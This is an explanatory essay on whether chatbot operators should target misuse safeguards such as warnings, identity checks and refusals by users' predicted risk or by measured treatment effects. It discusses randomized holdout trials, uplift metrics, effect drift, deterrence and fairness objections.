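| Method | A | B | C | D | Prevented by 10,000 warnings | Prevented by 20,000 warnings |
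|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, equal weights | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Staircase, ties broken at random | 7.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Constant shift in log-odds | 6.9 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Shift that varies with risk | 3.2 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| Average for each band | 2.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 1,200 | 1,700 |

The varying shift does well here partly by luck. The true shift shrinks as risk rises from band C to band A, as the model assumes. Contrary to that assumption, the true shift is also tiny in band D, but that band has so little harm to prevent that the error hardly matters.

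Athey and colleagues also tried a hybrid that adds a causal forest's estimate of each person's treatment effect to the regression. The regression then estimates from the data how much weight to give the forest. In the student trial, the hybrid did no better than the simple model, but in simulations with very large differences between students, it did about as well as the forest.

### Getting the baseline right

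The log-odds models need an estimate of risk without the warning, which a score trained on ordinary logs may not provide. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which tests whether language models handle this problem correctly when they write risk models, accepts three solutions:

- train only on people who did not get the intervention,
- weight those people so that they represent everyone, and give the others no weight, or
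- train on both groups with the intervention as an input, then predict the risk with the intervention switched off.

The paper rejects a method that reweights both groups but keeps treated people's outcomes in the training data, because the result mixes risk with and without the intervention.

Training on the holdout group alone causes another problem if the operator uses the same trial to estimate the warning's effect. The model partly overfits to the holdout users who happened to cause harm, giving them high risk scores. It can't overfit to warned users in this way, because their outcomes weren't in its training data. Among users with high predicted risk, the holdout group's harm rate is therefore inflated, and the warning seems to help high scorers more than it really does. Rekkas and colleagues avoid this approach, citing earlier research that found it biased predictions of benefit.

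This bias favours risk targeting, the policy the operator is trying to check. Rekkas and colleagues prevent it by training the risk model on both groups. Athey and colleagues predict each student's baseline using only the trees in the model that were not trained on that student's data. A misuse score that the operator finished training before the trial doesn't have this bias.

### A simulation and an advertising experiment

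Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared the approaches in a simulation with 50 features and trials of 128 to 32,768 people. The unadjusted score accurately predicted each person's outcome without treatment. They compared it with a causal tree, a single-tree relative of the causal forest. The causal tree used the same features but not the score.

The causal tree soon estimated effect sizes better than the unadjusted score did. But it needed at least eight times more data to match the score at deciding whom to treat, and over thirty times more to match it at ranking people. Every way of adjusting the score beat the causal tree on all three tasks. Linear rescaling worked best in small trials. The corrections worked best in larger ones, where the algorithm designed to improve the ranking performed best even at estimating effect sizes.

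The score had a built-in advantage in this simulation because features that raised a person's outcome without treatment also tended to raise the effect of treatment, with a correlation of 0.5. If the users most likely to cause harm ignore warnings, the correlation for misuse could be much weaker, or negative among the highest scorers. The simulation shows how valuable a good score can be when a trial is small, but an operator can't assume its own score is that good.

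The researchers then used data from experiments by Criteo, an advertising company. The data contain 13,979,592 records, 85% of them from people in the group that could see the adverts. Only 0.29% of people bought something, and the adverts raised that share by 0.12 percentage points. The outcome is rare, so in that respect the data are closer to misuse than the student trial is.

One of the scores they tested predicted who would visit the advertiser's website without seeing an advert. They trained it on a million people from the control group, then adjusted it with trials of 10,000 to 250,000 people. None of the methods improved the score's ranking of people. The methods designed to change the ranking made it worse, because the trial data were noisier than the original ranking.

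Adjusting the score improved estimates of effect size. With 40,000 people, linear rescaling reduced the squared error by about 70% compared with predicting the same effect for everyone, while the causal tree reduced it by nearly 60%. For picking the best 10% of people to target, the corrections did up to 1% better than linear rescaling, but only in larger trials.

The results were different for a cruder score, the single feature most closely related to website visits. This score initially ranked people less well, and once the trial was large enough, the corrections improved the estimates of effect size, the ranking of people and the choice of whom to target.

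Predictive scores probably work better for advertising than for misuse, so the cruder score is perhaps the better guide to what an operator should expect. The operator can't know in advance which of the two its own score resembles. Before it replaces the original ranking with the adjusted one, it should test whether the new ranking prevents more harm among users whose data it did not use for the adjustment.

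Fernández-Loría and colleagues also acknowledge that recalibration may not be the best use of the experimental data. If the operator still has the records behind the score, it could feed them directly into an effect model, and it is unclear whether that would work better than recalibration. Recalibration is most attractive when the records are gone or the operator wants one score for many interventions.

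### How much data each method needs

Rekkas and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on this, from 648 simulated scenarios modelled on medical trials. The table shows the typical error in predicting a patient's benefit, in percentage points, for two of their methods. One uses the shift that varies steadily with risk, and the other uses a flexible curve.

| True relation between risk and the shift in log-odds | Steady change, 4,250 patients | Flexible curve, 4,250 patients | Steady change, 17,000 patients | Flexible curve, 17,000 patients |
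|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Changes steadily | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Changes at an increasing rate | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Rises and falls | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

With 4,250 patients, the model that assumed a steadily changing shift was best or close to best in every row except the one where the shift was constant. In that row, the constant-shift model had an error of only 0.9 points, but its error rose to 2.7 points when the shift changed steadily and to 5.7 when it changed at an increasing rate. The flexible curve was clearly worthwhile only with 17,000 patients and a curved relation. Curves with more bends never did better.

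A statistical criterion did not reliably choose the right model. In some scenarios with 4,250 patients, it picked the constant shift about a quarter of the time even though that model was wrong. But a large trial doesn't always need a complex model. In GUSTO-I, a real trial of clot-dissolving drugs with 30,510 heart attack patients, the constant shift was adequate.

The number of harmful outcomes matters more here than the number of users. About 785 of the 4,250 simulated patients had the outcome that the treatment was meant to prevent. If only about 1% of chatbot users cause harm, an operator would need roughly 80,000 users to see as many harmful outcomes, and over 300,000 to match the larger simulation. These rough figures suggest that a log-odds model with one or two parameters is realistic for spam or scams on a large service, and that a flexible curve would need a very large trial.

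A causal forest needs even more data. When Athey and colleagues halved the number of students in their simulation, from 22,192 to 11,096, the forest performed best only if the differences between students were very large.

The total can also mislead. Suppose a trial has a million users, of whom 1,000 belong in band A. If the operator sorts everyone into ten equal bins by score, those 1,000 will make up 1% of the top bin, and their weak response will barely change the bin's average. The operator would conclude that warnings work well on its highest scorers, even though they work poorly on the most dangerous of them.

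The operator can avoid this by giving the very top of the ranking its own bin and holding out half of it. With 1,000 accounts, that leaves 500 per arm, slightly short of the 610 needed to detect the gap between bands A and B. The operator could keep the trial open until enough new accounts reach that level, but it would have to use the same version of the score throughout. After retraining, users with a given score may differ from those who had that score before, and the old adjustment may no longer fit.

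## Testing the recalibrated ranking and choosing who gets which intervention

A recalibrated ranking is a prediction that the operator can check for groups of users but not for single accounts. The operator sets aside some of the trial's users before fitting anything, then ranks them by the old score and by the new one. Near the top of each list, it compares warned users with holdout users, who got no warning.

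Suppose the operator sets aside another 40,000 accounts in the same four bands, warns a random half of each band, and finds the same harm rates as before. The old ranking uses the misuse score and puts the bands in the order A, B, C, D. The new one uses each band's average effect from the trial and gives B, C, A, D.

### Sorted groups and the calibration slope

The simplest check is to sort users by their predicted harm reduction, divide them into groups, and measure the effect in each group:

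group effect = E[Y(0) − Y(1) given that the user is in the group]

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, suggest requiring these effects to rise with the prediction, which makes the estimates more precise. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) omits that requirement. Omitting it suits misuse better, since the operator is looking for a drop in the effect among the highest scorers.

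Chernozhukov and colleagues also define the calibration slope, which Athey and colleagues used on the student trial:

slope = covariance of true and predicted harm reduction / variance of predicted harm reduction

The operator can estimate this slope by regression even though it never sees the true values. But even a slope of 1, which means the predicted differences are the right size on average, doesn't guarantee a good ranking. In the recalibration example, least squares ensures that the equally weighted line has a slope of exactly 1 in the four bands, but the line still puts band A first.

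### The uplift curve

An uplift curve plots how much harm the operator would prevent by warning the first k users on a list. *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data* (2026) gives the usual estimate, which for harm becomes

f(k) = k × (harm rate of held-out users in the top k − harm rate of warned users in the top k)

At 10,000 warnings, the new ranking's curve is 1,000 accounts above the misuse score's. Both curves end at 1,910, where the operator warns everyone.

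According to *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of a home blood pressure programme, such a curve rises where the treatment helps people, stays flat where it makes no difference and falls where it does harm. A flat stretch could also contain persuadable and provoked users whose responses cancel out.

Dividing the area under the curve by the number of users gives the curve's average height over all budgets. Effect targeting beat risk targeting on this measure in the earlier comparison.

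### Giving more weight to the top of the list

An operator that can warn only a few users cares mostly about the start of the curve. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, describe a family of measures that can take this into account. They start with the advantage of treating the top share u of the list:

advantage(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect among everyone

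A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of this advantage over all values of u. Equal weights give the AUTOC, and weights proportional to u give the Qini coefficient, which is the area between the uplift curve and the straight line for a random order. All of these measures are zero on average for a ranking unrelated to the effect.

| Measure, in percentage points | Misuse score | New ranking |
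|---|---|---|
| AUTOC | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Qini coefficient | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The misuse score is better than a random order by the Qini coefficient but barely better by the AUTOC, because the AUTOC gives more weight to the first users on the list, who are in band A. Yadlowsky and colleagues found in simulations that the AUTOC is better at detecting differences when only a small part of the population responds to treatment, and the Qini coefficient is better when the differences are spread widely.

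They also compared the two kinds of targeting on Criteo's advertising data, training on 320,000 people and testing on another 320,000. One ranking predicted who would visit the advertiser's website without an advert, and the other predicted the advert's effect on visits. Both did better than a random order. The effect ranking's AUTOC was 25% higher, but the Qini coefficients did not clearly differ, and for purchases the rankings did not clearly differ on either measure. The effect ranking's advantage was limited to about the top tenth of the list. Fernández-Loría and colleagues judged rankings of Criteo's users by the area under the uplift curve, which may be one reason they found no improvement from recalibrating a good score.

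The confidence intervals for the two AUTOCs overlapped, but the difference between the AUTOCs was clear because both rankings were tested on the same people and so shared much of their chance error. An operator should therefore calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

A ranking can also fail the test. Yadlowsky and colleagues built rankings on one of the blood pressure trials, SPRINT or ACCORD BP, and tested them and two standard heart risk scores on the other. None of the rankings, whether by risk or by effect, was significantly better than a random order. Either the patients' responses hardly differed, or trials with thousands of patients were too small to show who benefited most.

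### What a rule would have achieved

The operator can also estimate the total harm under any rule it is considering, without running a new trial for each. As when choosing cutoffs for particular groups, it uses only the users whose random assignment happened to match the rule:

harm rate under the rule = average of (Y × M / P)

where M is 1 if the user's assignment matched the rule and 0 if it didn't, and P is the probability of a match.

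If the rule is to warn only band B, the users whose random assignment matches it are the 5,000 warned users in band B, of whom 1,400 caused harm, and the 15,000 held-out users in the other bands, of whom 4,550 did. Each user had a 50% chance of matching, so each counts twice, which gives 11,900 harmful accounts. The same calculation for warning nobody gives 13,100, so warning only band B prevents 1,200 harmful accounts.

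Companies often assign customers at random to an old rule or a new one and compare the totals. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020), in *Efficiently Evaluating Targeting Policies*, call these champion versus challenger experiments and recommend a different design. One drawback is that these experiments include accounts that both rules treat the same way. With 10,000 warnings, the old rule warns band A and the new one warns band B, but neither warns bands C and D, so half the accounts in the experiment would add noise and no information about which rule is better.

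The weighted estimate becomes unreliable when few users received the assignment in the trial that the rule would give them. If the trial held out only 1% of a band, any estimate for a rule that gives the band no intervention depends on that 1%, with each user counting as 100. For this reason, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) favours rules that don't differ too much from the trial's assignment.

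### Why the test needs new users

Suppose a warning reduces harm by 3 points in each of 20 groups, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The largest of the 20 estimates will be about 6.7 points on average, so an operator that picks that group and reports its estimate will typically report more than twice the true effect. If the operator estimated the effect again in the same group with new users, the estimate would average 3 points.

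This error is called the winner's curse, and using a sophisticated model doesn't remove it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work. They designed the data so that no rule could do better than random assignment. When they used a model's predictions to evaluate the programme's assignment rule, as earlier studies had, it appeared to raise employment by around 60%.

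Training one model to choose the rule and a separate one to evaluate it doesn't reliably solve the problem, because both can make the same systematic mistakes. Bastani and colleagues recommend the weighted estimate on randomized data that played no part in choosing the rule. Of 55 papers they found in one management journal, all but two had relied on model predictions instead. (After the researchers behind one of the refugee studies heard the criticism, they established gains with a method that doesn't depend on a model.)

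When harmful outcomes are rare, setting data aside for testing leaves even fewer of them for training. The operator could instead divide its users into five parts and test a model on each part after training it on the other four, but the five tests aren't independent. In a simulation in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity* (Wager, 2024), combining the tests as if they were independent produced false positives 9.7% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Training each model only on the parts that came before the one it was tested on reduced the rate to 5.2%.

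Relying on a single random split also lets an analyst try new splits until the result looks good. Chernozhukov and colleagues repeat the split many times and report the median. Their method is safe but cautious. When effects varied in Wager's simulation, it detected the variation 21% of the time, compared with 66% for the sequential method.

### When an intervention is worth its cost

To decide where to stop, the operator needs a threshold:

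intervene if severity × harm reduction > cost

Severity is the damage that one harmful account does. The cost includes the operator's own expenses and the burden on legitimate users:

cost = operator's cost + (1 − baseline risk) × burden on a legitimate user

Baseline risk therefore matters even to an operator that targets users by treatment effect. If those users have a 1% risk of misuse, nearly everyone who gets the intervention is innocent, compared with one in five if the risk is 80%.

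Ranking measures can't show whether the threshold is in the right place. If a model doubles every prediction, the order stays the same, but more users pass the threshold. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) found this problem in data from a job-training study. Models chosen for their Qini coefficient gave treatment rules that performed about 14–15% worse than those of models chosen by testing the rules directly, and no better than those of models picked at random. Adjusting the threshold removed 81% of the loss, and the problem disappeared when the budget was fixed. This is one small dataset, but operators should generally test the decision they will actually make.

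### A warning, an identity check or a refusal

So far the operator has had only one intervention. Suppose it can now send a warning, require an identity check before any more help with hacking, or refuse all hacking requests for a month. It has tested all three against no intervention in three groups of users. The table shows invented results, in percentage points of harm reduction.

| Group | Baseline risk | Warning | Identity check | Refusal |
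|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time askers | 10% | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Apparent professionals | 4% | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Repeat evaders | 80% | 2 | 20 | 50 |

First-time askers are mostly curious and stop when they learn that someone has noticed. Most of the risk among apparent professionals comes from impostors, who ignore a warning but can't pass an identity check. Repeat evaders have tried many times to get around the safeguards.

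To compare benefits with burdens, the operator has to decide how many burdened legitimate users are as bad as one harmful account. Suppose it chooses 500 for warnings, 50 for identity checks and 25 for refusals. The burden on each legitimate user is then 0.2, 2 or 4 points, respectively. For first-time askers, 90% of whom are legitimate, a warning has a net benefit of 5 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 4.8 points. The other net benefits are calculated the same way, and all of them ignore the operator's own expenses.

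| Group | Warning | Identity check | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time askers | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | Warning |
| Apparent professionals | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | Identity check |
| Repeat evaders | 2.0 | 19.6 | 49.2 | Refusal |

Refusal prevents the most harm in every group, but it is the best choice in only one.

An operator that tested only warnings would learn that repeat evaders barely respond, move them down its list and perhaps leave them alone. That would be the worst mistake in this example. As with band A, a weak response to a warning is a reason to test a stronger intervention.

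Refusal would still have a larger net benefit than the identity check if half of the evaders it stopped went on to do the same harm with another service. Refusal's benefit would fall to 24.2 points, compared with 19.6 for the identity check, assuming the check displaced nobody.

The best choice also depends on how severe the harm is. If each harmful account did twice as much damage, refusal would narrowly become the best choice for first-time askers too, with a net benefit of 10.4 points compared with 9.8 for a warning. When a request could help someone make a toxin, the potential harm is so severe that refusal is worthwhile even if it prevents that harm extremely rarely.

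### When staff time is limited

Suppose that each warning takes a minute of staff time, each identity check 5 minutes and each refusal 15, mostly for appeals. If the operator can't afford the best choice for everyone, it should spend each extra minute where it adds the most benefit. Sverdrup, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Qini Curves for Multi-Armed Treatment Rules*, show how to do this by ranking upgrades as well as users:

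value of an upgrade = extra benefit / extra cost

In the example, the operator should proceed in this order:

1. Warn first-time askers (4.8 points per minute).
2. Check the identity of repeat evaders (3.9).
3. Upgrade repeat evaders from a check to a refusal (3.0).
4. Check the identity of apparent professionals (0.1).

A warning is never the right choice for repeat evaders, even on a small budget, because it yields only 2 points per minute and an identity check yields almost twice that. In Sverdrup and colleagues' illustration with synthetic data, two treatments used alone achieved gains of 0.54 and 0.60 on a given budget, while the best mixture achieved 0.75.

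The operator can test such a plan with the same weighted estimate as before. But with four equally likely options, only a quarter of users will be assigned the option that a given plan would choose for them, so the trial has to be larger.

### Why effects drift

A trial measures an effect at one time, and the result can go out of date even if the classifier is not retrained. Users may get used to a warning or learn that it has no consequences. If the model becomes more capable, its help with misuse becomes more dangerous, so refusing becomes more valuable.

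Other industries have faced this problem. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes two experiments in which similar subscribers got the same discount, but its effect over time differed. The researchers used only the newer data to choose future offers, and note that they could also have given the older data less weight. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system at the ride-hailing company Didi that keeps updating its estimates as customers' behaviour changes, described in *The Estimation of Continual Causal Effect for Dataset Shifting Streams*.

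Effects can also change as the same people are exposed for longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms agreed that effects often shrink or grow but rarely change direction. Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Facebook was measuring activity rather than harm, but a month-long test of a chatbot safeguard could mislead in the same way.

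The operator can't detect drift from warned users alone. If their harm rate in band B rises from 28% to 34%, either the warning has weakened or these users have become more dangerous. The operator needs a holdout group to tell which. If the holdout group's harm rate is still 40%, the warning's effect has halved, but if that rate has risen to 46%, the warning works as well as before.

A permanent holdout group shows the long-term effect, but the same users go without the warning for years. If the operator keeps rewording the warning, the comparison mixes the effects of every version, which Sigerson and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Drawing a new holdout group every few months shows how well the current version works on current users, but misses effects that take longer to appear. An operator that mainly wants to know whether its ranking still holds should probably redraw the group.

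The number of accounts the operator must hold out, and the extra harm that results, depend on how small a change it wants to detect. Suppose it compares each new group with the original trial, which had 5,000 users per arm in band B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the effect from 12 percentage points to 6, it would have to hold out about 700 of the band's next 10,000 accounts. If the warning still worked as well as before, about 84 more accounts would cause harm as a result. Detecting a complete failure would require holding out only about 140 accounts, and about 17 more would cause harm if the warning still worked. If the warning had stopped working in band B, moving 10,000 warnings to band C would prevent 500 accounts from causing harm.

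Repeated trials can also help the operator predict how an effect will change. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) used a large archive of headline experiments to test two ways of estimating effects at a later time. One used repeats of the same trial, and the other linked different trials through a version they had in common. The estimates from repeated trials were less precise but followed the true effects more closely. An operator that plans to release a new model could therefore repeat its warning trial shortly before and after the release, using the same version of the misuse score both times.

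## Reasons to keep targeting by predicted risk

An operator could run all of these trials and still have good reasons to target by risk. One reason is that trials can't measure everything. A few harms are too serious to test, and a trial on individual users doesn't measure how a rule affects everyone who knows about it. An operator also owes its users things such as equal treatment and an explanation, and a larger trial wouldn't settle what it owes them.

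### Harms too serious for a trial

Suppose a safeguard works perfectly, so the harm happens only in the holdout group. The formula for the size of a trial then simplifies to

users per arm ≈ 7.85 / baseline risk

If one user in 10 million would cause a catastrophe, the trial needs about 79 million users per arm, and about eight catastrophes can be expected in the holdout group. That number stays the same however rare the harm is, because the required sample grows in proportion as the risk falls. To find out whether a safeguard works, an operator might accept eight scams but not eight epidemics.

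It therefore has to rely on judgement about how likely and how severe the harm is, but a rough judgement can be enough. If refusing a dangerous request prevents an epidemic with 100,000 deaths once in 10 million refusals, every hundred refusals save one life on average. Even if the operator had overestimated the effect tenfold, every thousand refusals would still save one life on average.

The trial is also open to an objection of principle, because the possible victims haven't agreed to it and nobody could compensate them. On this view, an operator shouldn't knowingly leave open a route to mass death to learn something, even if the knowledge might save more lives later.

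However, a severe risk doesn't justify a safeguard that stops nobody, so the operator still has to judge the safeguard's effect. Experts can at least attempt this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if there were also measures against jailbreaks and a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The drop is an estimate of harm reduction, but for the safeguards as a package and not for particular users.

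Such estimates can be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, which uses "uplift" in its AI safety sense, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with the result of a randomized trial. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

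| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about nine people succeeded in total, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the trial provides little evidence about what current models add. But it shows that researchers can test some of the steps toward a catastrophe without risking one.

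Someone who supports a particular safeguard on these grounds should change their mind if testers with realistic skills can easily get around it, or if people do just as well at the dangerous task without the chatbot. The argument also gives only limited support to targeting by predicted risk. Blocking everyone who asks how to make a toxin doesn't require the operator to rank users, and spam and scams are common and mild enough that operators can test safeguards against them.

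### Deterring people who never get a warning

If users know that an operator bans anyone who tries to write ransomware, some of them won't try. An ordinary holdout trial doesn't measure this benefit because users in both arms know the same rule. Effect targeting could reduce the benefit, since an operator that leaves its least responsive users alone rewards them for not responding.

*Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (Munro, 2020) analyses what happens when people know a targeting rule and adapt to it. In one example, a shop wants to give half-price coupons only to customers who wouldn't buy otherwise, and identifies them by the items they leave in their online carts. Some customers who would have paid full price then start leaving items too, as happened when Alibaba tried a similar promotion. With Munro's invented figures, the shop earns $5.63 per customer if everyone who leaves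 an item gets a coupon. It earns $5.70 if each of them has a 75% chance of getting one, because fewer full-price customers then leave items to get a coupon.

Chatbot users could also exploit a targeting rule, though to avoid restrictions rather than obtain them. If an operator stopped restricting accounts that had ignored earlier warnings, users who would normally respond to a warning could ignore it to avoid being restricted. The trial's estimates of who responds would then be out of date, because the policy based on them had changed how users behave.

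When restrictions depend on predicted risk, users avoid them by looking less dangerous. Some will make fewer harmful requests, as the operator wants, but others will disguise their requests or spread them over several accounts. Munro finds that the best rule depends on who adapts. In a second example, a company offers an upgrade to customers who complete a certification course, and only those who would benefit find the course worth taking, so the best policy is still to treat everyone with a positive effect. Vetted access for security professionals may work similarly if the identity check is much harder for impostors to pass. When the wrong people adapt, Munro's remedy is to add some randomness rather than return to risk scores.

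Deterrence also depends on whether users believe the operator will follow its own rule. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models a person who gains b by breaking a rule and loses γ if caught, so monitoring deters them once the probability of being monitored reaches b/γ. Doubling the penalty should therefore halve the monitoring needed. But in two versions of the model, in which the enforcer can't commit to a policy in advance, raising the penalty doesn't reduce violations. An operator that decided every ban by its predicted benefit might have a similar problem, because users would have less reason to believe its threats.

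Most evidence on penalties comes from people who have already received one. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) studies a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. Higher fines alone reduced reoffending only slightly, but higher fines combined with more penalty points, which accumulate, reduced it by 4.6 percentage points. The extra points also led more drivers to name someone else as the driver. Strikes on a chatbot account might likewise deter some users and prompt others to open a second account.

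Deterrence can also be an argument against risk targeting. Harcourt, in *Against Prediction*, argues that concentrating enforcement on people with high predicted risk may increase total crime if they respond less to enforcement than everyone else. Suppose an operator moves all its monitoring to 10,000 high scorers, whose risk falls by 2 percentage points, while the risk among the 90,000 other users rises by 0.5 percentage points because nobody is watching them. The change prevents 200 harmful accounts and adds 450. Moskos, reviewing the book, finds the idea intriguing, "but more as theory than as practice". Harcourt acknowledges in the book that American data on police searches don't measure how strongly different groups respond.

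To measure deterrence, an operator would have to randomize the rule instead of the user. It could publish different rules for different organisations, give people time to learn them, and compare harm among users who never get an intervention. In the four-band example, warning band B instead of band A gains 1,000 accounts. Weaker deterrence would cancel that gain only if it raised the risk by an average of 2.5 percentage points across all 40,000 accounts. That seems unlikely for warnings, which most of band A ignores, but more plausible for bans. Supporters of the deterrence argument should give it up if sparing unresponsive users made no difference to anyone else. An operator can also avoid rewarding stubbornness by using a stronger intervention on users who ignore warnings.

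### Two users who did the same thing

Suppose Lena and another user, Tom, send the same requests and have the same baseline risk of 8%. The operator predicts that an identity check would lower Lena's risk by 3 percentage points and leave Tom's unchanged, so it checks only Lena. She could fairly complain that the operator treats her worse than Tom because she is easier to influence. Sharma and Wilder's welfare weights don't account for this complaint, since they concern how much good a policy does and for whom.

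Responsiveness may also vary with language, age or nationality. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) warns that assigning treatments by their effects can create disparities by age, gender or race. For example, a warning in English might reduce misuse by 5 points among fluent readers and by 1 point among everyone else. Effect targeting would then put most of the burden on fluent readers and give less protection to people harmed by the other group's misuse. It would be more sensible to translate the warning, because the difference comes from its language and not from users' willingness to follow rules.

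Risk targeting has fairness problems too. Mayson, writing about criminal justice in the Yale Law Journal, argues that risk assessment produces racial inequality because all prediction uses the past to guess the future, so removing race from the inputs or adjusting the algorithm doesn't solve the problem.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a mathematical result that supports the same conclusion. If two groups have different rates of harm, a calibrated score can't in general give them equal rates of false alarms. Suppose the score is 50% for 200 of 1,000 security workers and for 20 of 1,000 other users, and zero for everyone else. Suppose also that these scores are exactly right. An operator that restricts everyone with a score of 50% will restrict 11% of the innocent security workers (100 of 900) but only 1% of the other innocent users (10 of 990).

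Lena's complaint can also be answered directly. If checking Tom would prevent nothing, doing so would make the two equal but burden him without protecting anybody. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) describes a view of fairness in which people have a claim to an intervention if they would benefit from it. Misuse interventions mainly benefit potential victims, so on this view potential victims may have the strongest claims, and those claims favour effect targeting.

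An operator could target by both baseline risk and treatment effects, but *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) shows that this may still not equalise outcomes between groups. *Fair Policy Targeting* suggests first excluding any policy that could be improved for one group without making another worse off, then choosing the fairest of those that remain.

The worry that users will be treated differently because of language, age or nationality should shrink if an audit finds that equally risky users in different groups get similar treatment, or if the gaps close once the operator improves the intervention. An audit wouldn't persuade someone who believes that equal conduct always deserves equal treatment. But that person should also object to a misuse score that differs between two users because one has an older account, and may prefer fixed rules about conduct to targeting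 by predicted risk or by treatment effect.

### What an operator can tell a user

Targeting by predicted risk can give users an explanation they can check, such as "We restricted your account because you asked for working ransomware three times." The user can say that someone else was using the account, show that they had permission to test a network, or stop asking. Targeting by treatment effect might produce the explanation "We warned you because warnings work on people like you," which gives users nothing to correct because it doesn't refer to anything they did.

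Wang and colleagues argue that people can contest an automated decision only if they get an explanation, can see the data and details of the model behind it, and have a way to get mistakes corrected. In their view, none of the eight systems they studied in detail gave people a satisfactory way to contest decisions. They also describe the Dutch welfare scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud and the cabinet eventually resigned.

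But an operator that uses a misuse score can't always give the first explanation either. If the score combines hundreds of signals, the honest explanation may be "your account resembles others that caused harm". A rule about conduct lets the operator give a clear reason based on the user's own behaviour, and the operator can use effect estimates to write such a rule. For example, if a trial showed that an identity check prevents more harm than a warning, the operator could announce that anyone who asks for exploit code three times in a week must pass the check.

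Wang and colleagues recommend considering broad categories of this kind. Their example is the early distribution of Covid vaccines in the United States, where priority depended on factors such as age and occupation. People could work out when their turn would come and argue about whether the order was fair. But attackers can also read a chatbot operator's public rule and stop after two requests to avoid triggering it.

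An operator could test how much the type of explanation matters by randomly varying what it tells restricted users, then measuring how well they understand the decision and how many mistaken restrictions their appeals correct. If explanations based on effects did as well as explanations based on conduct, the practical part of this argument would fail, though some people would still find it disrespectful to single someone out for being persuadable.

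### Criticisms that apply to both kinds of targeting

Wang and colleagues define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They identified 47 possible examples, in areas such as bail, hiring and credit, and raised seven objections to the practice. The table applies these objections to misuse.

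| Objection | Risk targeting | Effect targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Applies fully | Largely avoids it, if the estimates come from a trial |
| The measured outcome isn't the one that matters | Applies | Applies equally |
| The data come from different conditions | Applies, because logs reflect past safeguards | Applies, because effects change after a trial |
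| Individual outcomes are hard to predict | Applies | Applies more, because effects take more data to estimate |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Applies | Applies, and differences in responsiveness can add to it |
| People can't contest the decision | Applies, less so if the score reflects clear conduct | Applies more |
| People game the system | Applies | Applies, and may reward stubbornness |

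The first objection is the main reason to doubt risk targeting. Wang and colleagues add that a focus on prediction can narrow the choice of interventions. Courts have used risk scores to decide whom to detain before trial, even though reminding defendants of their court dates reduces the number who fail to appear. An operator with a score that predicts misuse well might similarly think of bans first.

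The critique applies to a score that estimates what an account will do next month, but not to a classifier that refuses a request because of its content, since that classifier isn't predicting anyone's future. Wang and colleagues would require developers to justify predictive systems, and to give a stronger justification when a decision imposes a burden, has severe consequences or leaves people little choice. A brief warning therefore needs much less justification than a ban that cuts a security professional off from a tool they need for work. Wang and colleagues also allow private companies more latitude than governments.

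Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among people who meet a minimum standard. An operator might draw lots for scarce reviews anyway to create a holdout group, and doing so would also give users with similar records the same chance of a review. They caution that lotteries may be unsuitable where equal treatment matters more, as in setting bail. For the same reason, an operator could reasonably draw lots for reviews but not for permanent bans.
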